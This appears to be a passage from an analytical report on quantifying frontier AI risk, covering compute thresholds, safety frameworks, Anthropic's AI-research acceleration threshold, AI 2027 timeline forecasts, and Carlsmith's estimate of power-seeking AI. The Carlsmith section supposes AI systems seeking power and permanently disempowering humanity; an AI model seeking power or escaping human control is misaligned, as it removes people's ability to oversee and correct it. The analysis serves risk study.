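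These figures were easy to write into law but are poor measures of danger. If better algorithms make each operation about 3 times as effective every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then $10^{25}$ operations in 2026 achieve what $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ would have in 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on their number. The ability of a model trained at the legal threshold therefore rises every year. Training compute also leaves out the computing power that a model uses while it works. In one hacking test cited by Anterola and colleagues, results improved by up to 59% when agents could process 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off.

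SB 53 covers risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no numerical limit on the probability of those risks. Instead, it requires large developers to publish their own frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million when they violate them.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

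The companies did especially badly on stating how much risk they will accept. None of the twelve scored above 10% on this criterion, and none expressed acceptable risk as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't say what probability of such harm would be too high. xAI gives a figure for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind declined to set criteria for acceptable risk for its misaligned AI thresholds because it considers them exploratory. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds, usually because they relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift".

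The scores rate documents rather than conduct, and many depend on the graders' judgement. The graders work for SaferAI, which also helped the company G42 write the framework that ranked third. Some frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since they were graded. But the finding on risk tolerance required little judgement, because the graders only had to check whether each document contained a probability.

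### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues tried to supply the missing connection between ability and harm. For misuse, they calculate the expected yearly harm from each route $j$ that an attacker can take:

$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_j \times h_j$$

For each route $j$, $N_j$ is the number of attempts per year, $P_j$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h_j$ the average harm when it does. Without any help from AI, they put phishing for login details at 80 million attempts, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, which gives $80 billion a year. If AI raised the number of attempts by a tenth and changed nothing else, the additional harm would be $8 billion. They add up the additional harm over all routes and multiply it by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access over the internet, lower for vetted customers,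 and possibly above 1 for a model that anyone can download. In principle, the danger begins at the level of ability where the result exceeds an agreed limit.

**Hacking** is the area with the most data. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They measure ability with a test in which an AI agent has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. No model completed all the steps until April 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They estimate that public access to a model as able as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm, compared with their reference limit of $1 billion. To stay under that limit, the developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

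The comparison is rough. The $1 billion comes from SB 53, where it applies to a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion consists of small frauds spread over a year. The calculation also leaves out what defenders gain from AI. Still, the conclusion about public access holds under assumptions that greatly reduce the figure. If the world's losses are at the bottom of the interval, the figure falls to about $14 billion, and if defenders also cancel all the additional harm from phishing, email fraud and common malware, nearly $4 billion remains. Whether access for vetted customers would be safe enough depends on guesses, because Anterola and colleagues themselves chose the success rates, the split between routes and the release factors, and they didn't carry the uncertainty through to the result.

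Under their proposed threshold for hacking, a model triggers extra safeguards once its rate of completing the whole 32-step attack, with a budget of 100 million tokens, is distinguishable from zero. They chose that point because it marks a visible jump in ability. They did not derive it from the dollar calculation, and they would keep it even if those figures changed.

To prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the matter, the rule requires the lower end of a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a success rate, to be above zero. But a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero (it is about 0.25% for 1 success in 10 attempts), so one lucky attempt still decides the matter.

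The method failed for biological weapons. An attack must succeed at every stage from planning to release, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. This limits how much help with one stage can achieve. If a group already has an 80% chance of getting through the planning, perfect advice on planning multiplies its overall chance of success by at most 1.25. The main obstacles are obtaining materials and acquiring hands-on laboratory skill, although Anterola and colleagues think that better design tools and laboratory automation are reducing these obstacles.

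They found no usable value for any term in the formula. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the yearly number is effectively zero, nobody has observed the whole chain, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Cybercrime estimates can be checked against statistics, but no such data exist for these attacks. Models have saturated the written questions on planning, and there is no agreed test for the practical stages. Anthropic's own trials measured how much AI improves the laboratory protocols that people write. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set as a warning signal. Opus 4.6 helped slightly less. The samples were small and the published figures have no confidence intervals, so these results could all be noise.

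Anterola and colleagues could therefore only describe what a biological threshold would look like. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a Monte Carlo simulation would combine their ranges. The threshold would be crossed if, for example, the chance of success had doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulations, mainly because of help at the difficult stages. The experts' estimates for those stages are still missing. Meanwhile, companies have acted out of caution. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having crossed its biological threshold without definitive evidence that it had. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4, and later wrote that its higher threshold, taken literally, already covers many models.

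**AI research** is the domain closest to superintelligence, since systems that speed it up could lead to much more able systems sooner. Anterola and colleagues abandoned expected harm as a measure here, because such a speed-up has no precedent, and looked for a threshold that all three companies had implicitly accepted. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is double the normal pace, which Anterola and colleagues take as an average over a year. A year at double pace puts a company one year ahead of the trend. At five times the pace, it gains four extra months every month, so it is a year ahead after three months. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a threshold of five times the trend for at least three months.

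The test used scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 16 points a year. The recent rate is 2.66 times the earlier one, well under five times.

The companies' thresholds are equivalent only if the faster pace lasts exactly as long as assumed. A company that doubled its pace and kept it there would be five years ahead of the trend after five years but would never cross the common threshold. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their measure lags, because a new model's effect on research shows up only in later models. They also lack the data to separate AI's contribution from that of more computing power. Because the threshold is not linked to harm, crossing it would show that progress is fast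 but not how dangerous the systems have become.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a good test of how far a defined threshold helps, because it includes a number and the company has more data than anyone on whether it has been crossed. Crossing it requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. "Twice the rate" means two years of normal progress in one. If effective computing power grows ninefold in a normal year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

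This is a much higher threshold than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on computing power and experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that an AI as useful as having all staff work four times faster would make progress only about 1.75 times faster. Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at executing well-specified experiments, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

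Anthropic first argued that it was below the threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey behind it had a small sample and coarse questions, and earlier METR research had shown that accurate answers to such surveys are hard to get. In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

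METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company, from August to late October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen people and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the underlying estimates, which vary a good deal.

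| Way of estimating | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index, its own models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

METR gives two possible reasons for the drop to 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer, unreleased models in its data. The article also reports METR's warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks, which may overstate progress, and that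 the earlier rate may have been unusually low, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

The choice of index adds further doubt. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic tasks, and that the top scores on Epoch AI's depend mainly on mathematics. He thinks Anthropic's is the better guide to whether AI will speed up its own development. The answer can also depend on the shape of the curve fitted to the data, and Epoch AI tried several, from a straight line to an exponential.

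Staff gave far higher figures in informal polls, with users of the most capable internal model reporting that they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

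METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. This share matters because Anthropic's threshold compares progress with what would happen without AI's contributions. If progress runs at 2 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies progress by $2/1.2$, or about 1.67. Anthropic would then have reached the threshold compared with the old rate, but not compared with a present-day company without AI. If the true speed-up is 3, the second comparison gives about 2.1, and Anthropic would have crossed the threshold either way.

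Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster. Even the full evidence was not decisive. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

People who had seen at least the public report still reached different conclusions. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on the report and the wording of Anthropic's policy, the company seems to have crossed the threshold already. The blogger Zvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and writes that the results did not surprise him. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic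 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research. He defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic's position changed within days. It had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 placed that model below the threshold but described the assessment as uncertain. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two documents are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.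 The policy's phrase "observe or expect" permits this, but it meant that Anthropic decided whether it had crossed its own threshold by forecast rather than measurement.

Even an accurate measurement of the models' ability would not have shown where the danger begins. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That threshold is meant to sit below the level of ability at which models become dangerous, but nobody knows how far below.

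### Calculating with an unknown threshold

An analyst can put the unknown danger level into the calculation as a probability distribution. In the following example, all the figures are illustrative.

Count ability in doublings above today's level. These could be doublings of METR's time horizon, for instance. Suppose a forecaster expects $A = 10$ doublings by some date, with a standard deviation of 2, and believes that the danger begins at $D = 14$ doublings, with a standard deviation of 3. If both are normally distributed and independent, the gap $A - D$ is normal too. Its mean is $10 - 14 = -4$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.6$. The chance that ability crosses the danger level is the chance that the gap is above zero:

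$$P(A > D) = \Phi\left(\frac{10 - 14}{\sqrt{2^2 + 3^2}}\right) = \Phi(-1.11) \approx 13\%$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If we keep the forecast of ability fixed and change only the beliefs about the danger level, we get the following results.

| Expected danger level (doublings) | Standard deviation | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 | 13% |
| 14 | 6 | 26% |
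| 11 | 3 | 39% |
| 17 | 3 | 3% |

The answer ranges from 3% to 39% even though every row uses the same forecast of AI progress. A perfect forecast would not help much. If the forecaster knew that ability would rise by exactly 10 doublings, the first row would change from 13% to 9%.

An error of three doublings would matter just as much in the danger level as in the forecast, but the forecast can be checked. On METR's recent trend of one doubling every 131 days, three doublings take about 13 months, and forecasters can check every few months whether they are on track. Nobody has a comparable series of data on where the danger begins. A forecaster can move the danger level by three doublings without contradicting any observation, so the final probability depends mostly on the threshold the forecaster assumed.

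The calculation still works when the forecaster is less certain about the danger level. Here, the added uncertainty raises the chance of crossing it from 13% to 26%, because the expected danger level is above the forecast. If the expected danger level were 8 doublings, below the forecast, the same added uncertainty would lower the chance from 71% to 62%. As the standard deviation grows, the chance approaches 50% from either side. A forecaster who knows almost nothing about the danger level and gives it a standard deviation of 30 doublings gets 45%, which looks alarming but contains hardly any information.

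A little evidence does constrain the result. With a standard deviation of 30, the distribution puts a 32% chance on the danger level being below today's ability. If today's systems are not yet past the danger level, the forecaster can rule out that part of the distribution, and the 45% falls to about 19%. This observation changes the estimate more than any improvement in the forecast could, but it only rules out the lower end of the range and can't distinguish a danger level of 11 doublings from one of 17.

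Each of these percentages is the chance of reaching a level of ability at which a catastrophe becomes possible. To get the probability of a catastrophe, the forecaster still has to multiply by the chance that one happens once that level is reached.

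## How are arrival dates forecast when the milestone cannot be measured?

The chance that AI crosses a danger level by a certain date depends on how fast its abilities grow, but the milestones people care about, such as being able to replace every researcher at an AI company, have no test. Forecasters instead extend the trend of a quantity that testers already measure and guess what value it will have when an AI reaches the milestone. Because nobody can check the guess, they give it a wide probability distribution.

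METR's time horizon is the usual stand-in. If it keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time to the milestone is

$$T = d \times \log_2\frac{H_{\text{req}}}{H_{\text{now}}}$$

where $d$ is the doubling time, $H_{\text{now}}$ the present horizon and $H_{\text{req}}$ the horizon that the milestone is thought to require. In May 2026 METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports. The table counts months from that measurement. It uses a doubling time of 3.6 months, close to METR's figure for 2024 and early 2025, and one of 7 months, METR's figure for 2019 to 2025.

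| Horizon required | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 21 months | 40 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 34 months | 65 months |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 12.7 | 46 months | 89 months |

If the forecast started from 16 hours, the longest 50% horizon that METR's old task suite could measure reliably, every row would need 2.4 fewer doublings. The one-month task would then be 12 or 24 months away, and the ten-year task 37 or 72 months away, depending on the doubling time.

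Because the formula uses the logarithm of the target task length, a vague target changes the forecast fairly little. A ten-year task is 120 times as long as a one-month task, but it adds only 6.9 doublings, or about two years at the faster pace. An error in the doubling time matters more because it multiplies the whole result. The formula also assumes that some finite horizon corresponds to the milestone and that the doubling time stays constant, and forecasters dispute both assumptions.

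### The AI 2027 model

The best-known forecast of this type accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, whose members include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario describes month by month how AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and one of its two endings is human extinction. US Vice President JD Vance referred to it in an interview, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience, called it a work of fiction, according to HotNews' *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

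The dates came from a model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) that predicts when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive. Such a system could do any coding task that the best engineer at the company that built it can do, 30 times faster. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 copies for each of its research engineers. The model used the 80% time horizon as a stand-in for this milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic chose these inputs, with 80% intervals in brackets.

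| Input or result | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Horizon required | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% | 40% |
| Median arrival date | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) |

Lifland and Jurkovic put the requirement at about six months for the actual work of an AI company. Lifland translated that into ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are easier than real work. His interval for the requirement spans a factor of 14,400, or more than five years of progress at 4.5 months per doubling.

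The simple formula gives much later dates than the model did. Going from 15 minutes to ten years takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months, which gives a date of spring 2031. Jurkovic's shorter requirement gives the end of 2028. Two assumptions about acceleration account for most of the difference. In the superexponential version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, because a system that can handle a one-month task may need few new skills for a two-month task. The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, so each calendar day brings more than a day's worth of progress. Even the version labelled "exponential" includes this speedup.

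The forecasters did not fully trust the model's output and adjusted it for factors outside the model. After these adjustments, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave 2033. The scenario therefore moved faster than most of these forecasters expected.

### What the critics found

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which objects mainly to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the doublings never total more than 45 months, however many there are. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value, passing any requirement, even a trillion years. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to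 15 nanoseconds. With a constant doubling time, this change would have delayed the milestone by more than 13 years. In the model, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

titotal also fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's data. They matched the data about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other predicted a horizon of a few months. This is model uncertainty, and eleven data points can't remove it.

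The treatment of AI-assisted research had a similar flaw. When run backwards, the equation implied that AI's help made AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated that the speed-up to algorithmic progress was 3 to 30%. People also shared a graph from the scenario's website as the model's prediction, but the model did not produce it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the graph did not represent the model, dropped one argument for the superexponential curve, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. Lifland had already started to revise the model, and the new version moved the medians of his two methods from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. He conceded that the exact curve was a fairly arbitrary choice, but still thought a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was a serious possibility. The revised models put the chance at about 25 to 40%.

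The critique is right about the choice of curve, since the data don't favour a 10% reduction over 5% or none, and the forecast date depends heavily on that choice. But a model that leaves out AI's effect on research also assumes that the effect is zero. METR's later finding of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that this assumption would have been wrong, though it doesn't show that the original equation was right.

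### Changing the stand-in

The AI Futures Project's next model, from around the end of 2025, forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029, and HotNews reported the change as a reprieve for humanity. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median to mid-2028. It shortened the estimated doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months and cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. The second change is a matter of judgement, and by the formula above it brings the date forward by about seven months.

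Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead stopped relying mainly on time horizons in their August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wrote that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AIs will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, compared with about two hours on OpenAI's own research.

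Their preferred stand-in became coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that the extra output, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for the extra output, and a required uplift of 20. The extra output then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

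Uplift gives forecasters a less vague target than a time horizon does, but its present value is less certain. Kokotajlo's simple version uses a required uplift of 20 and the full model gives 32, which changes the forecast by less than four months. A METR study found a present uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave 4, which is probably too high, since the forecasters suspect that employees overestimate their own gains. The milestone is 44 months away, in the spring of 2030, if the present uplift is 1.04, and 13 months away, in September 2027, if it is 4.

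The full model also uses a third stand-in, the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weak evidence, because one person chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but admitted that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

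### Checking the scenario against events

*AI 2027* included numbers and dates that could be checked later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on the predicted quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to 75%.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
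| OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |

The comparison with METR's time horizons shows how much a forecast's grade depends on the baseline. The 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph. Someone who checked METR's new results against the graph would have concluded that the forecast was too fast, although the model's pace was about right.

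*Checking in on AI-2027*, a review from outside the group, found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. By August 2026, the group itself estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. It judged its section on coding automation in early 2026 accurate, and its estimate that Chinese models would trail by about six months roughly right. But China had not merged its AI projects, which the scenario predicted would happen in mid-2026. The scenario also predicted that its leading company would by then be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, a standard the group doubts Anthropic and OpenAI meet.

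This is a good record for such a detailed forecast, but most of it concerns trends that were already under way in April 2025, such as rising benchmark scores and revenue. The extreme part of the scenario is the feedback loop in which AI systems that do AI research build better versions of themselves, and correct predictions about revenue are very weak evidence for it. The quantity most closely related to the loop, AI's help with software research, was also well behind schedule, largely because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

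A scenario gives a month for each event, so critics can check it. titotal could find the faults because the inputs and code were public. But detail can also mislead, because each added event makes a story easier to imagine and less likely. If ten events each have a 90% chance, given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is 35%. The story of 2027 can therefore be convincing and coherent without being likely.

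### The revision of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic was the first direct evidence about the feedback loop, and it brought the forecast dates much closer. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that one would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that before 2028 an AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

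They had inferred from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They then tried several ways of estimating the new date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
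| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much faster they work | mid-2028 |
| Rerun the August model, keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and needs the most caution. When a model assigns less than 4% probability to what then happens, either its inputs or its structure must be wrong. Keeping only the few simulations that match what happened assumes that only the inputs were wrong. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

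Little public evidence supports the 1.7 figure. It rests on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration, and the report's evidence that training compute did not explain the speed-up is redacted, as 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be making progress only about 1.2 times faster. The forecasters also estimated 1.2 for May 2026, so in that case the feedback loop would not have strengthened in six months.

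Other people moved in the same direction but less far. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date greatly. The post also quotes Lifland as saying his median for this milestone had moved from about 2030 to 2027. A three-year move after one report shows how much the forecast had depended on a quantity nobody had yet measured well.

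### Why other forecasters expect much later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives dates decades later. It answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report. Its milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047.

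The headline date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the milestone doesn't arrive this century. Including it makes the chance by 2050 only about 40% and moves the median to roughly 2057. (This is a rough calculation from the medians of separate questions.)

Part of the gap arises because the forecasts answer different questions. A superhuman AI researcher only has to do AI research, and a company could have one long before anyone sells a system that outperforms lawyers, accountants and managers. The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, whereas the panel's question allows for regulation and other delays.

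The panel also doubts that the trends will last. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, but gave only a 50% chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes just 1.2 doublings, so this forecast implies that growth would slow sharply after 2026. Some experts may have expected limits such as a shortage of data or computing power, and others may not have compared their two answers. Before the survey closed, Mythos Preview had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so at least the start of the forecast looks too slow.

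Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, knows METR's report and still has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, records a discussion in which Erdil and Kokotajlo both trace their disagreement to the "software-only singularity". In this hypothesis, AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Each improvement produces better AI researchers, which make the next improvement sooner. Ten years of progress might then happen in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance within three years because he thinks the loop may stall without more computing power and data. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

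Erdil's and Kokotajlo's medians make their forecasts look further apart than they are. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI automates all work by 2028 if the loop takes off and around 2045 if it doesn't. Raising the probability that the loop takes off from 45% to 55% then moves a forecaster's median from the 2040s to 2028. Erdil puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20% and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, but both agree that even the lower figure calls for serious preparation.

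Better measurements of AI research may not settle the arrival date either. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) largely confirmed METR's findings on how much AI speeds up AI research, but argues that people have drawn too much from them. A forecast of superintelligence also has to cover the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that surpasses experts in every field. The AI Futures Project's model treats this step as one more research milestone, while people who expect long timelines think it depends on slow outside work, such as collecting data in medicine or law. METR's report has no data on this step, so someone who accepts all its figures can still agree with Erdil about 2040.

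## Can the risk be calculated by breaking a scenario into steps?

Someone who was sure when a very capable AI will arrive would still need to estimate the probability that a catastrophe follows. A common method is to list the steps that must all happen for the catastrophe to occur, estimate the probability of each, and multiply these probabilities.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that one type of disaster happens by 2070, in which people build AI systems that make plans to reach their goals, the systems seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and humanity permanently loses control to them.

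The table shows his probability for each premise, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The low and high values are invented to show how sensitive the result is.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand power, and beat the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% | 40% | 90% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 60% | 95% |
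| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 40% | 85% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.35%** | **35%** |

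Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. This includes extinction and futures in which people survive but have no say over what happens.

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and would have added one or two percentage points for similar disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but left the six original numbers in the report.

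The third and fifth premises lower the overall estimate most. On the third, Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to make an AI that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it encounters, and he thinks testing, regulation and legal liability would discourage companies from releasing systems of doubtful safety. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the disempowerment of everyone. Damage on that scale might also provoke bans or other strong responses.

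The calculation doesn't need a scale for AI ability, because Carlsmith describes the dangerous systems in words and puts his uncertainty about when they will exist into the first premise. Even if better forecasts of ability made that premise certain, the product would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%, so his later figure of more than 10% is probably not due to a shorter timeline alone.

The results in the low and high columns differ by a factor of about 100, although no single premise differs by more than a factor of 3.5. Carlsmith ran a similar test and got a range from about 1% to about 40%. He also said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he had in mind.

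### Do long chains push the answer down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an advocate of AI safety research, calls one common error in such calculations the "multiple stage fallacy". In a well-known example from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each. Silver multiplied these to get about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fifth should go up, and a forecaster who writes down all six numbers at once can easily forget this.

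The same mistake could matter a great deal for AI. Suppose either all the low values in the table are right or all the high ones are, with an even chance of each. The average for the fifth premise is 45%. But if the first four premises come true, the high values are almost certainly right, and the chance of the fifth is 68%. Multiplying the six averages gives 6%, while updating at every step gives the correct answer, 17.8%.

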